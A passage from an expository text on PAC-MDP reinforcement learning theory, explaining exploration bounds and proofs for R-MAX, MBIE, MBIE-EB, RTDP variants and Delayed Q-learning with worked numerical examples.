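On the remaining, "risky" steps, Pr(W) is at least p = ε/(2Vmax). The proof limits the number of risky steps but does not establish how well the agent acts on them. From each risky step, the agent has a chance of at least p of soon using up part of ζ.

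Strehl and colleagues use the standard result that if a coin lands heads with probability p, then on the order of (k/p) ln(1/δ) tosses give at least k heads with probability at least 1−δ. If the agent had many more than (ζ/p) ln(1/δ) chances to cause an event, it would probably cause more than ζ events, which the learning complexity condition does not allow.

However, risky steps can't be treated as separate coin tosses, because the windows they start can overlap. Suppose H = 46 and steps 1,000 to 1,045 are all risky, so each starts its own window of 46 steps. If the agent escapes once, at step 1,045, the escape falls into all 46 windows, and 46 risky steps have used up only one unit of ζ. The published proof deals with this in a single sentence, which treats a success within H steps as a coin landing heads.

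The missing argument is short. Start at the first risky step and mark off a window of H steps. Go to the first risky step after the end of that window, mark off another, and continue. These windows do not overlap, and every risky step lies in one of them. Each window has a chance of at least p of containing an event, whatever happened in the earlier ones, so events arrive at least as fast as heads from a coin with probability p. The known set cannot change before the first event in a window, so that event is one that ζ counts. At most ζ windows can contain an event, and the coin lemma limits the number of windows to the order of (ζ/p) ln(1/δ). Each window contains at most H risky steps, which gives

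$$H \cdot \frac{2V_{\max}}{\epsilon}\cdot\zeta\cdot\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

up to a constant factor. Substituting the formula for H gives the bound in the theorem. The failure probability is 2δ because the three conditions may fail with probability δ and the coin may be unlucky with probability δ.

The factor H reflects a real delay, not just the bookkeeping. An agent might need 45 steps through known states to reach a fork, where it enters an unknown state with probability 0.005 and otherwise returns to the start. Every step is risky, but the agent has only one chance to escape per trip, so it needs 200 trips of 46 steps on average.

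Langford describes a variant of the learning goal in which someone reviews a finished run and marks a limited number of steps as exploration, with a guarantee that the agent acted near-optimally on all the others. The proof shows that marking the risky steps is enough. Only someone who knows the true transition probabilities could do this, because Pr(W) depends on them. The marking also includes steps on which the agent did nothing wrong. For example, the agent that knows the valley but not the ridge is almost certain to escape within 46 steps, so its step is risky. But moving is the best action in the valley, and if the agent breaks ties in favour of staying once it is on the ridge, it makes no mistake.

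### The cost of one unit of ζ

In the running example, H is about 46 steps and Vmax is 10, so the threshold for a risky step is 0.1/20 = 0.005. An event with probability 0.005 per window takes 200 windows on average, and the ln(1/δ) term multiplies this by 3. With all hidden constants set to 1, the bound is 46 × 200 × 3, or about 27,600, steps per unit of ζ. An algorithm with ζ = 1,000 could make mistakes on up to 27.6 million steps.

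None of these numbers depends on the example's ten states and two actions. With a million states, the bound per unit of ζ would be the same, but ζ would be much larger.

This guarantee is weaker than the running example requires, because the theorem allows a loss of 4ε = 0.4 and a failure probability of 2δ = 0.1. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 in 19 runs out of 20, the algorithm has to run with ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.025. The horizon then becomes about 60 steps, the threshold drops to 0.00125, and the bound rises to about 177,000 steps per unit of ζ. ζ usually rises too, since more precise estimates need more data.

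The coin lemma accounts for part of this, because it multiplies k by ln(1/δ). Adding them is enough, since 2(k + ln(1/δ))/p tosses give k heads with probability at least 1−δ. *Bayes-CPACE* (2018) uses a count of this form to extend the argument to agents that start with a prior over possible worlds and have continuous states. With ζ = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the additive form reduces the running example's bound from 27.6 million steps to 18.5 million. At δ = 0.000001, the multiplied form's bound rises to 127 million steps, while the additive form's rises only to 18.7 million.

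### Agents that meet only two of the conditions

One-state worlds are enough to show that none of the three conditions follows from the other two. Suppose the state has two actions, "low", which always gives a reward of 0.5, and "high", which always gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 10, and always taking the low action has a value of 5. Each agent in the table takes the low action forever, so it makes a mistake on every step.

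| Agent | Estimates | Known pairs | Optimism | Accuracy | Learning complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low start | low 5, high 0 | low only | fails: 5 against 10 | holds: 5 against 5 | holds: 2 events |
| All known | both 10, never changed | both | holds | fails: 10 against 5 | holds: 0 events |
| None known | both 10, never changed | none | holds | holds: 10 against 10 | fails: an escape on every step |

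The low-start agent begins with both estimates at 0 and happens to try the low action. It correctly learns that repeating this action forever is worth 5, and it never tries the other one, which it still rates at 0. This is the greedy agent in the valley from the beginning of the subject. Its estimate for the action it takes is accurate, but it fails because nothing leads it to try the better one.

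The all-known agent leaves both estimates at the maximum and breaks ties in favour of the low action. Because every pair counts as known, the imaginary world is the same as the true one, where the agent's policy earns 5 instead of 10. Optimism alone does not help an agent that never lowers its estimates when rewards fall short of them.

The none-known agent has the same table and takes the same actions, and only the analysis differs. With no known pairs, any action gives 10 in the imaginary world, so the agent's estimate is perfectly accurate there. But every step is an escape, so no finite ζ can bound the number of escapes. No other choice of known set works either. If the low action is outside the set at infinitely many steps, the escapes never end. If it is inside the set from some step on, accuracy fails from that step on.

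Suppose an agent in the same world starts its estimates at 10 and does learn. It tries the low action once and lowers that action's estimate to 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. It then tries the high action, finds that 1 + 0.9 × 10 is still 10, and keeps taking it. The run has two escapes and one changed estimate, so ζ = 3. The agent makes one mistake, on its first step, while the theorem with constants set to 1 would allow about 83,000.

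Learning complexity also counts changes to the estimates, because an agent that keeps switching between near-optimal policies may never carry any of them out. This can happen even if every pair is known and the table is always optimistic and accurate, so that the greedy policy at each moment is near-optimal in the true world.

A four-state example shows why the theorem limits changes to the estimates. The states are in a row, and the discount factor is 0.9. The two end states give a reward of 0.1 on every step and the agent can never leave them, so each has value 1. The two middle states give no reward. From either one, going to the nearer end has value 0.9, which is optimal, and going to the farther end has value 0.81. Suppose the agent starts in the left middle state and prefers going right, but each time it reaches the other middle state, it changes its table so that it prefers to turn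 back. Each table gives the preferred direction an estimate of 0.9 in both middle states. Optimism therefore always holds, and accuracy always holds for ε = 0.1, because the estimate exceeds the greedy policy's value by at most 0.09. There are no escapes. The agent meets every condition except the limit on changes, yet it walks back and forth forever and never receives a reward.

This matches the point in the proof where the agent has to keep following π_t for H steps. The proof depends only on the number of steps on which something changes, however many entries change at once, so Zehfroosh and Tanner define ζ as the number of timesteps with a changed estimate plus the number with an escape. This matters for an algorithm like R-MAX, which recomputes its whole table at once. In the running example it does so at most 20 times, but each recomputation can change up to 20 estimates, so counting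 every change separately could add 400 to ζ instead of 20.

### How little "greedy" and "known" require

The theorem covers only greedy algorithms, but Strehl and colleagues point out that this is hardly a restriction, because any algorithm is greedy if we assign an action value of 1 to the action it chooses and 0 to all the others. The theorem also covers algorithms that compute their action-value estimates on demand instead of storing them in a table.

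The relabelling does not make the theorem apply to every agent, because the new labels must also meet the three conditions. An estimate of 1 is optimistic only where the optimal value is at most 1 + ε, so in most worlds the labels would have to be higher. A β-greedy agent has a more basic problem, because its random choices look greedy only if the labels change whenever it randomly departs from its usual action. With a fixed β these changes never stop, so no finite ζ exists. The conditions restrict how often an agent's estimates may change and how they relate to its behaviour.

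The known set is even less of a burden on the algorithm, because the agent doesn't have to store it, use it or be able to work it out. In Kakade's analysis, an R-MAX agent could list its known states by looking at its counters. Zehfroosh and Tanner analyse an algorithm that combines R-MAX with Delayed Q-learning. In their analysis, a pair is known if the agent has tried it a fixed number of times, or if its estimate exceeds the right-hand side of the Bellman equation by no more than a small margin. That side uses the true rewards and transition probabilities, which the agent does not know, so the agent cannot work out which pairs are in the set. The set still depends only on the agent's history, as the theorem requires, because the true rewards and transition probabilities are fixed and the history determines the estimates.

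*Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the 2009 theorem to a new model-free algorithm, using a known set modelled on the one for Delayed Q-learning.

Finding a suitable set is usually the creative part of such a proof. With the one-state agents, for example, a set that is too large makes the agent's estimates look too high in the imaginary world, so accuracy fails, while a set that is too small turns ordinary behaviour into escapes, so ζ grows. The set may depend only on past history because the comparison between the two worlds holds the imaginary world fixed while the agent acts for H steps. If the set could depend on how those steps turned out, there would be no fixed world to compare with and no well-defined chance of escaping from it.

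### From the 2006 proposition to the 2009 theorem

The two versions have the same structure, and their three conditions have the same names. They differ in what optimism requires, what reward the imaginary world gives for unknown actions, and what the count depends on. The 2009 version also states explicitly that the known set may depend only on the past.

The 2006 optimism condition required Q_t(s,a) to be at least Q*(s,a) − ε for every state-action pair. The 2009 condition requires only that the highest estimate in each state, V_t(s), be at least V*(s) − ε. This is weaker, because if no action is underestimated by more than ε, the highest estimate must be at least V*(s) − ε. In the one-state world, if the high action has its correct estimate of 10 but the low action has an estimate of 0 instead of the true 9.5, the table violates the 2006 condition and satisfies the 2009 one. The underestimate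 is harmless because the agent has no reason to take the low action anyway. The stronger condition was never necessary for the proof, because the last line of the chain compares only V_t(s_t) with V*(s_t).

The PAC-MDP condition relaxes optimism in a simple way, by allowing a slack of ε. Researchers have since relaxed it further in work on regret, which is how much less reward an agent collects over a run than the optimal policy would. Lee and Oh (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism*, build an algorithm whose estimates need not be fully optimistic. It adds a bonus to each estimate that is inversely proportional to the number of times the agent has tried the action. The algorithm achieved the sharpest regret bound known at the time for problems with finitely many states and actions.

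In the 2006 version, the imaginary world had one extra state, with a reward of 0. An unknown action gave its whole estimate as a single reward and then led to this state. For an estimate of 10, the agent received 10 immediately and nothing afterwards, whereas in the 2009 version it receives 1 on every step forever. Both have a discounted value of 10. Unlike the 2006 version, the 2009 version keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so its imaginary world is an ordinary MDP of the same kind as the true one, and the cut-off lemma applies to it directly.

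The most useful change in the 2009 theorem is that it replaces 1/(1−γ) with Vmax in the bound on the number of steps that are not near-optimal. If nothing is known about the world in advance, Vmax equals 1/(1−γ) and the 2006 and 2009 bounds agree up to a constant. Before 2009, the bound for every agent had to allow for one unlucky event losing it the largest value possible in any MDP, rather than the largest value possible in the kind of MDP it is in.

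In the ten-state lock with γ = 0.9 and a reward that sends the agent back to the start, the most valuable state is the last one, and it is worth only 1.54 because the next reward is always ten steps away. If the designer knows this and starts every estimate at 1.54 instead of 10, the threshold for a risky step rises from 0.005 to 0.033, since an escape can now lose the agent much less value. The number of steps per unit of ζ drops from 27,600 to about 4,200. Strehl and colleagues also let the designer supply a separate starting estimate for each state-action pair, called an admissible heuristic, as long as it is never below the true optimal value.

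Later authors have combined parts of the two versions. Zehfroosh and Tanner use the 2009 imaginary world and optimism condition with the 2006 count. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) applies the same escape argument to tasks in which the reward depends on what the agent did earlier. Its algorithm, QR-Max, learns the surroundings and the rule that tracks past events as separate components. The proof assigns each escape to the first component that the agent did not yet know, and the total number of these assignments plays the role of ζ. For the running example, the threshold is again 0.005 and the horizon is 53 steps. The logarithm in the bound also grows with the number of assignments, so a limit of 1,000 escapes would give about 105,000 steps per escape, nearly four times as many as in the 2009 theorem.

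## 2005 to 2009: the conditions checked for learners that build a model

R-MAX is the simplest algorithm to check against the general theorem, because the agent itself keeps track of which actions it has tried often enough. Strehl and colleagues did this in 2009 for a version that differs slightly from Brafman and Tennenholtz's. Until a pair has had m trials, its estimate stays at the admissible heuristic U(s,a), which is 10 for every pair in the running example if the designer knows nothing in advance. After m trials, the agent plans with the average reward R̂(s,a) and the observed frequency T̂(s′|s,a) of each next state. Its estimates for such pairs are the solution of

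$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The agent uses only the first m trials of each pair, so it has to solve these equations only when a pair reaches its m-th trial.

### R-MAX and the three conditions

The known set contains the pairs with at least m trials. It depends only on the past, and it changes only when a pair reaches its m-th trial, which is itself an escape. The proof assumes that m is large enough that, throughout the run, every policy's value from every state in the learned model $\hat M_{K_t}$ is within ε/2 of its value in the known state-action MDP. Both models give an unknown pair the value U(s,a), so they can differ only on known pairs.

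Optimism then follows in three steps:

$$V_t(s) \;\ge\; V^*_{\hat M_{K_t}}(s) - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} \;\ge\; V^*_{M_{K_t}}(s) - \epsilon \;\ge\; V^*(s) - \epsilon$$

The first step allows for error in planning and the second for error in the model. The third needs no such allowance, because replacing the true value of an unknown pair with the upper bound U can only raise a state's value.

The accuracy condition requires the agent's greedy policy to earn nearly as much in the known state-action MDP as the estimates predict. The same bound on model error establishes most of this, but the planning has to be more precise than optimism requires. In the running example, the published pseudo-code runs 53 rounds of value iteration, which brings the estimates within 0.05 of the model's optimal values. A greedy policy based on these estimates can still lose up to 2 × 0.05/(1−0.9) = 1. Thirty more rounds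 reduce this maximum loss to 0.05, so the fix takes little extra computation.

Kakade's counting argument shows that the learning complexity condition holds. Known state-action pairs stay known, so there are at most SAm escapes. In the running example, replanning adds at most 20 to the bound ζ.

A good starting value can lower the count. If U(s,a) is below V*(s) − ε, the agent never tries that pair, because some other action in the same state always has a higher estimate. Only the remaining pairs count towards ζ. But a starting value just above V*(s) saves no trials, because R-MAX does not lower an estimate until the m-th trial.

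Knowing that two state-action pairs behave alike also saves trials, as in QR-Max, the algorithm in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 past situations to tell apart, an R-MAX agent that treats every combination of state and situation as a separate state has to try 100 pairs m times each. QR-Max learns the 20 ordinary state-action pairs once for all situations. If the rule that changes the situation is deterministic, one observation of each of the 50 combinations is enough to learn it, so the count is 20m + 50 instead of 100m.

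### How many trials make a pair known

The required m depends on how precise the model has to be and on how many trials give that precision.

A version of the simulation lemma answers the first question. Take any policy and let Δ be the largest difference between its values in the two worlds. Suppose that each average reward is off by at most α, and that the errors in a pair's next-state probabilities add up to at most τ. On a single step, the reward error contributes at most α. The transition error moves a probability of at most τ/2 from some next states to others, which changes the value by at most γτVmax/2 if no value exceeds Vmax. Everything else comes from later steps and is at most γΔ. Solving for Δ gives

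$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{\alpha + \gamma \tau V_{\max}/2}{1-\gamma}$$

In the running example this is 10α + 45τ. To keep Δ below ε/2 = 0.05, the errors in the ten next-state probabilities can add up to only about 0.001.

This calculation assumes that the model can misplace another τ/2 of probability on every step, even when most of the probability is already misplaced. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the probability that is still in the right place and obtain a bound that cannot be improved, even by a constant factor. With γ = 0.9, exact rewards and τ = 0.3, the older bound is 13.5, which is useless because no value exceeds 10, and theirs is 5.7. The two bounds are nearly equal for small errors (0.0450 and 0.0448 at τ = 0.001), so the sharper lemma hardly changes m.

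The second question is how many trials make the total error in the next-state probabilities small. That total is twice the error in the probability of the worst group of next states, meaning the group whose frequency the agent overestimates most. There are 2^S − 2 groups to consider, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for each one, and adding up the failure probabilities gives, with probability at least 1−δ′,

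$$\tau \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\left[\ln(2^S-2) + \ln(1/\delta')\right]}{m}}$$

The logarithm of 2^S is proportional to S, so the number of trials per pair grows linearly with the number of states. To cover the rewards and transitions of every pair, Strehl and colleagues set δ′ = δ/(2SA). Up to a constant factor, the result is

$$m = \frac{V_{\max}^2\,\left(S + \ln(SA/\delta)\right)}{(\epsilon/2)^2\,(1-\gamma)^2}$$

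With the constant set to 1, m is about 6.4 × 10^7 in the running example. Using the explicit constants from the two inequalities above gives about 2.6 × 10^7, so the first estimate has the right order of magnitude.

The S in this formula is really the number of states that one action can lead to. With a million states and two actions, the bracket is about a million if each action can lead to any state, and about 20 if each action can lead to only two. In the second case, the agent needs about 50,000 times fewer trials of each state-action pair.

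### From trials to mistakes

The general theorem uses m to bound the number of mistakes. In the running example, with constants set to 1, the bound is the product of five numbers.

| Quantity | Formula | Leading factor | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs | SA | SA | 20 |
| Trials of each pair | m | S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) | 6.4 × 10^7 |
| Windows needed per escape | 2Vmax/ε | 1/(ε(1−γ)) | 200 |
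| Steps in each window | H | 1/(1−γ) | 46 |
| Allowance for bad luck | ln(1/δ) | – | 3 |

The product is about 3.5 × 10^13 mistakes. Ignoring logarithms, the general bound is of the order of

$$\frac{S^2 A}{\epsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^6}$$

One factor of S comes from the number of state-action pairs and the other from the number of next-state probabilities the agent has to learn for each pair. Two of the three factors of 1/ε come from the precision of the estimates, since halving an error takes four times as many trials. The third arises because a step counts as risky even when its chance of escape is small. The required precision also accounts for four of the six factors of 1/(1−γ), because the simulation lemma allows errors of at most order ε(1−γ)².

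Kakade's bound has only three factors of the horizon because he rescales all values to lie between 0 and 1. An error of ε on the original scale is an error of ε(1−γ) on his. The bound has the cube of the error in its denominator, so converting it to the original scale adds the other three factors.

The running example's margin of 0.1 requires lowering both ε and δ to 0.025, which raises m to about 10^9 and the bound to about 3.8 × 10^15.

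The actual number of mistakes can be far lower than the theorem's bound. In the ten-state lock, an R-MAX agent with m = 6.4 × 10^7 tries each wrong action m times, and each try in state k takes k steps. It opens the lock at most m times before the last pair becomes known. The total is at most 65m steps, or about 4.2 billion, and the agent acts optimally from then on. The theorem's bound is 8,000 times larger because it assumes that escapes are hard to bring about, whereas in the lock each takes about three steps. Even 4.2 billion steps is far more than a deterministic lock should require.

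Using the lock's tighter Vmax of 1.54 lowers the bound from 3.5 × 10^13 to about 1.3 × 10^11. The bound grows with the cube of Vmax, because m grows with its square and the number of steps counted per escape grows linearly with it.

### Data from a path the agent chooses

Hoeffding's inequality applies to independent draws, but an agent collects its data along a path, and the outcome of one trial can determine whether there is another. Strehl and Littman give an example with three states and a single action. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability, and state 3 leads only to itself. An agent that estimates the probability of going from state 2 to state 1 from its first 20 visits to state 2 can make the twentieth visit only if it returned to state 1 after each of the first 19. Its estimate is therefore either 0.95 or 1, although the true probability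 is 0.5.

So it is false that an agent with 20 trials probably has a good estimate. The proof still holds because only one run in 524,288 reaches a twentieth visit.

Strehl and Littman prove that the agent is no more likely to try the pair m times and get a bad estimate than m independent draws are to give one. The probability that the agent tries the pair m times and sees a particular sequence of outcomes is a product with one factor per trial. The i-th factor is the chance that the agent makes an i-th trial, times the chance of the given outcome. The first chance is at most 1, and by the Markov property the second is the same as for an independent draw. The product is therefore at most the probability of the same sequence in m independent draws, and adding over all misleading sequences gives the result. In the three-state example the two sides of the bound are equal, since 20 independent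 draws also begin with 19 returns with probability 1/524,288.

Another way to picture this is that each pair has its own list of outcomes, written in advance, and the agent reads the next entry each time it tries the pair. The first m entries on each list are independent whatever the agent does, because its choices affect only how far it reads. An R-MAX agent uses exactly those m entries, so the analysis needs one good estimate per pair, rather than one at each of infinitely many moments in the run.

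In 2009, Strehl and colleagues pointed to a second approach, which doesn't assume independence. The difference between each outcome and its expected value averages zero given everything that happened before it, so the running total of these differences is a martingale, and versions of the same inequalities hold for martingales.

### Using the data before the m-th trial

An R-MAX agent learns nothing from a state-action pair's first m−1 trials, whereas model-based interval estimation (MBIE) uses each trial immediately. MBIE is based on a bandit method in which the agent computes a confidence interval for each action's mean reward and takes the action whose interval has the highest upper end. Wiering and Schmidhuber extended this method to MDPs in 1998, but their intervals had no rigorous justification. Strehl and Littman supplied better intervals and, in 2005, the first proof that MBIE is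 PAC-MDP.

An MBIE agent keeps two intervals for each pair. After n trials, the interval for the mean reward extends $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_R)/(2n)}$ to either side of the average. The interval for the transitions contains every probability distribution whose total distance from the observed frequencies is at most the bound on τ given above, with n in place of m. Here δ_R is the chance that the reward interval does not contain the true value, and δ_T is the same chance for the transition interval. The agent then plans as though the true world were the most favourable the intervals allow. Strehl and Littman call this the Pangloss assumption, after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that we live in the best of all possible worlds.

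The most favourable world is easy to find. For each pair, the agent adds half the allowed distance to the probability of the most valuable next state and subtracts the same amount from the least valuable ones. Suppose δ_T is 0.001 and the agent has moved 100 times from the valley, reaching the ridge 50 times. The allowed distance is then 0.39, so the agent plans with a 0.69 chance of reaching the ridge. If it already knows the ridge, it estimates the value of moving as 8.62, while the correct value is 8.18 and an R-MAX agent would still estimate 10.

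The proof has the same parts as the one for R-MAX. If all the intervals contain the truth, the true world is one of the candidates, so the best candidate is worth at least as much and the agent is optimistic with no slack. After m trials the intervals are so narrow that the assumed world is close to the true one, which gives accuracy. The model changes only during the first m trials of each state-action pair, so it changes at most SAm times.

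The resulting bound is the same as for R-MAX except for slightly worse logarithmic factors. R-MAX needs one good estimate per state-action pair, whereas MBIE needs all its intervals to be correct at every count from 1 to m, so each interval can fail with probability at most δ/(2SAm).

R-MAX and MBIE have equal worst-case bounds but can perform differently, even in an MDP with one state. Suppose a safe action always pays 0.6 and a risky one pays 1 half the time and otherwise nothing, with γ, ε and δ as in the running example. An R-MAX agent values the risky action at 10 until its m-th trial, so it takes that action about 19 million times, with constants set to 1. An MBIE agent stops taking the risky action after about 1,100 trials, when the upper end of the action's confidence interval falls below 0.6. Strehl and Littman argue more generally, by comparing the two algorithms with their bandit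 counterparts, that MBIE is provably better in at least some MDPs. They left open how to express the advantage in terms of properties of the MDP.

### Why the agent stops learning after m trials

In the 2005 version, an MBIE agent updates its model indefinitely. The chance of failure for an interval based on n trials is proportional to 1/n², and the sum of 1/n² over all n is finite, so the total stays below δ/2. The 2008 version corrects errors in the earlier analysis and discards everything after the first m trials of each state-action pair.

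Strehl and Littman say they impose the limit mainly for the proof. Every change to the model produces a new policy, and the value of an agent whose policy keeps changing is hard to track. The limit keeps the number of changes finite, which the general theorem requires of any table of estimates. It also bounds the computation. In practice, the agent does better with a very large m or no limit.

The theorem thus gives a guarantee for an agent that throws away good data, which few people would build. The loss is small if m is large enough for the proof, because the estimates are already very precise after m trials. The loss can be serious if someone picks m = 5 to save time, because the agent then never corrects an estimate based on five unlucky trials.

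### A bonus in place of an interval

*MBIE-EB*, introduced in the 2008 analysis, replaces the search for the most favourable world with an exploration bonus. The agent solves

$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

where n(s,a) is the number of trials of the pair, up to m, and the constant β, which has nothing to do with the β of random exploration, is

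$$\beta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2SAm/\delta)}{2}}$$

This is an ordinary planning problem with slightly higher rewards, so any MDP solver can handle it.

The proof of optimism shows where this formula comes from. For each trial of a pair, consider the sum of the reward and γ times the optimal value V* of the state that followed. The agent cannot compute this sum, but its expected value is Q*(s,a), and it always lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over n trials is very unlikely to fall more than β/√n below Q*(s,a), and the bonus makes up for that shortfall. Value iteration starts from estimates that are too high, and if they are at least Q* before a round, the bonus keeps them at least Q* after it, so they never drop below Q*.

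No factor of S appears in this argument, because V* does not depend on the agent's data. The accuracy condition brings the factor back, because the agent's policy and estimates come from the same data as the model, and the proof therefore needs a model that is accurate for every policy the agent might end up with. That requires a good estimate of the whole next-state distribution, which is the only reason the bound for MBIE-EB still has S² in it. Much of the later work on better bounds, which a later section describes, avoids this step.

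In the running example β is about 35. A bonus received on every step totals ten times its size, so the bonuses alone can exceed the largest possible value until the agent has tried each action about 1,200 times. At m = 6.4 × 10^7 trials the bonus has fallen to 0.0044 and adds at most 0.044 to any estimate, which is within the 0.05 the proof allows for it.

The bound is also used in other proofs. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies agents that do not always see their reward. Its algorithm tries to observe rewards in some episodes and to earn them in others, and the proof applies the MBIE-EB bound directly to the episodes meant for observing rewards.

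### One backup per step

An R-MAX agent in the running example solves its model at most 20 times, but an MBIE or MBIE-EB agent must solve its model again whenever its data change, possibly 1.28 billion times with the same m. Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), a planning method that Barto and colleagues published in 1995, avoids solving the model. After each step, an RTDP agent recomputes only the estimate for the state-action pair it has just tried, by putting its current estimates into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation once. This update is called a backup.

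Strehl, Li and Littman (2006), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning Bounds for RTDP and Rand-RTDP*, analysed an agent that does this with the true model, so it has only the values to learn. They changed the algorithm so that the agent accepts a new estimate only if it is lower than the old one by at least a small margin. A pair counts as known if its Bellman residual, the amount by which its estimate exceeds the result of a backup, is less than the margin. Each escape therefore lowers an estimate by at least the margin, and no estimate can fall below zero, so the number of escapes is limited.

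The margin must be at most ε(1−γ) for accuracy, because the residuals on successive steps add up. In the running example it is 0.01, so each estimate can fall at most 1,000 times, and ζ is at most 20,000. At 27,600 steps per unit of ζ, the theorem allows up to about 550 million mistakes, even for an agent that knew the world completely from the start. Without the margin, the agent could make ever smaller corrections forever, and ζ would be infinite. Strehl and colleagues left open whether the original algorithm is PAC-MDP.

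RTDP-RMAX combines the two ideas. The agent leaves a pair's estimate at 1/(1−γ) until it has tried the pair m times, and from then on does one backup with the learned model each time it tries the pair. The known set from the R-MAX analysis doesn't work here, because a pair can have m trials and still have an estimate of 10 that doesn't match the learned model. An agent with such a table might stay in the valley, for a value of 2. Strehl and colleagues therefore count a pair as known only if it has had m trials and has a small Bellman residual in the learned model.

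Suppose that an agent in the valley has completed its trials and learned the exact model, but all its estimates are still 10. Ties go to staying, and every attempt to reach the ridge happens to fail. The agent stays first, and the backup lowers the estimate for staying to 9.2. Moving is now the best action, and its backup gives 9. The agent then stays again, which lowers that estimate to 8.48, and moves twice, which lowers the estimate for moving to 8.55 and then 8.35. It stays once more, and the estimate for staying falls to 7.83. From then on the agent always moves, and four more backups lower the estimate for moving to 8.19. The next backup would lower it by less than 0.004, so if the margin is 0.005 the agent rejects the change, and the valley's two estimates are settled after ten changes. An R-MAX agent would have done all this planning before taking its next step.

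The estimates in this example never drop below the model's optimal values, and this holds in general. If every estimate on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is at least the model's optimal value, the result is too, whatever the order of the backups. Since the model is close to the true world, the agent is optimistic up to a small error.

Planning gradually adds few mistakes. If the error budget is split equally between the model and the residuals, the margin is ε(1−γ)/2 = 0.005, which allows 2,000 changes per pair and 40,000 in total. The trials needed to learn the model already account for up to 1.28 billion escapes. The leading term of the bound is therefore the same as for R-MAX, S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶), but gradual planning takes much less computation. In the running example, a backup reads at most ten next states, while solving the model with 53 rounds of value iteration reads 10,600.

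RTDP-IE does the same for MBIE-EB. Its backup includes the bonus β/√n from the first trial, and a small constant replaces the bonus after m trials. It also accepts only changes that lower an estimate by at least the margin. Its bound is the same, apart from logarithmic factors. Because the agent does not update the estimates of other state-action pairs, what it learns about one state affects the estimates at a distant state only as it travels between them.

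One backup can take a lot of computation if an action has very many possible next states. The 2006 analysis of RTDP includes a randomised version, Rand-RTDP, that replaces the full sum over next states with an average over random draws from the model. The number of draws grows only with the logarithm of S, but it also grows with 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴). The running example needs about ten million draws, while the full sum has ten terms. Rand-RTDP therefore saves work only when an action can lead to many millions of states.

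## 2006 to 2009: the conditions checked for Delayed Q-learning

Before 2006, every algorithm proved to be PAC-MDP stored a model of the world and solved it to choose actions. Q-learning does neither, but the proofs about it did not cover exploration. Even-Dar and Mansour had shown that Q-learning comes close to the optimal values in a polynomial number of steps, provided that something else makes the agent try every state-action pair at regular intervals, which no policy can do in some MDPs. Phased Q-learning, which Kearns and Singh analysed in 1999, assumed idealised exploration that samples every pair at once.

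Kakade had also left open whether an agent needs as much experience to act well as it needs to learn a full model of its environment. *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl, Li, Wiewiora, Langford and Littman, 2006) showed that it does not. Its algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, is PAC-MDP with a bound that grows linearly with SA, up to logarithmic factors.

"PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" (2006) calls an algorithm model-free if its memory grows more slowly than the S²A numbers of a full model, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. A Delayed Q-learning agent keeps five numbers for each state-action pair. With a million states and two actions, it stores 10 million numbers, while a full model stores 2 trillion transition probabilities. The gap is smaller where each action leads to only a few states, since a model can leave out the transitions that never happen.

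### Waiting for m samples

The agent starts with every estimate at 1/(1−γ) and always acts greedily. Each time it tries a pair (s,a), it records one sample, r + γV(s′), where r is the reward and V(s′) is its current highest estimate in the next state. It changes nothing until it has m samples. It then attempts an update by comparing their average with the current estimate:

$$\text{if}\quad Q(s,a) - \text{average} \;\ge\; 2\epsilon_1, \quad\text{then}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow \text{average} + \epsilon_1$$

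Otherwise the estimate stays as it was. Either way, the agent discards the samples and starts a new batch.

Adding the small constant ε₁ to the average protects the agent against an unlucky batch that makes an action look worse than it is. The threshold of 2ε₁ ensures that every successful update lowers an estimate by at least ε₁. As with the margin in RTDP, estimates therefore only fall and change a finite number of times.

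Attempts could still go on forever, and an unlucky batch would eventually push an estimate below the true value. The agent therefore keeps a LEARN flag for each pair. It turns the flag off when an attempt fails and no estimate in the table has changed since the batch began. While the flag is off, the agent collects no samples for the pair. Any later change to any estimate turns the flag on again, because the pair's estimate may now be out of date.

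In the valley and ridge example, suppose that m = 10 and ε₁ = 0.1, values much too crude for the proof, and that ties go to staying. The agent first stays in the valley ten times. Every sample is 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2, so the estimate for staying drops to 9.3 after adding ε₁. The estimate for moving is still 10, so the agent now tries to move. Suppose it reaches the ridge on the third attempt. It stays there ten times, and every sample is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The attempted update fails, the algorithm turns off the flag, and the agent stays on the ridge forever, which is optimal. It never completes its batch for moving from the valley, so that estimate remains at 10, although the true value is 8.18.

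Ordinary Q-learning would compute the same average if it weighted the k-th sample of a batch by 1/k, but it changes its table on every step. Strehl and colleagues point out that Delayed Q-learning's update is also a Bellman backup, plus ε₁, in a model built from the last m trials of the state-action pair. The agent uses this "sparse" model once and then discards it. Choosing an action and recording a sample takes time at most proportional to ln A.

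### Checking the three conditions

The 2006 paper contains its own proof. The 2009 version uses the general theorem with ε₁ = ε(1−γ)/3, which is 0.0033 in the running example.

The known set contains the pairs whose estimates are nearly consistent with the rest of the table:

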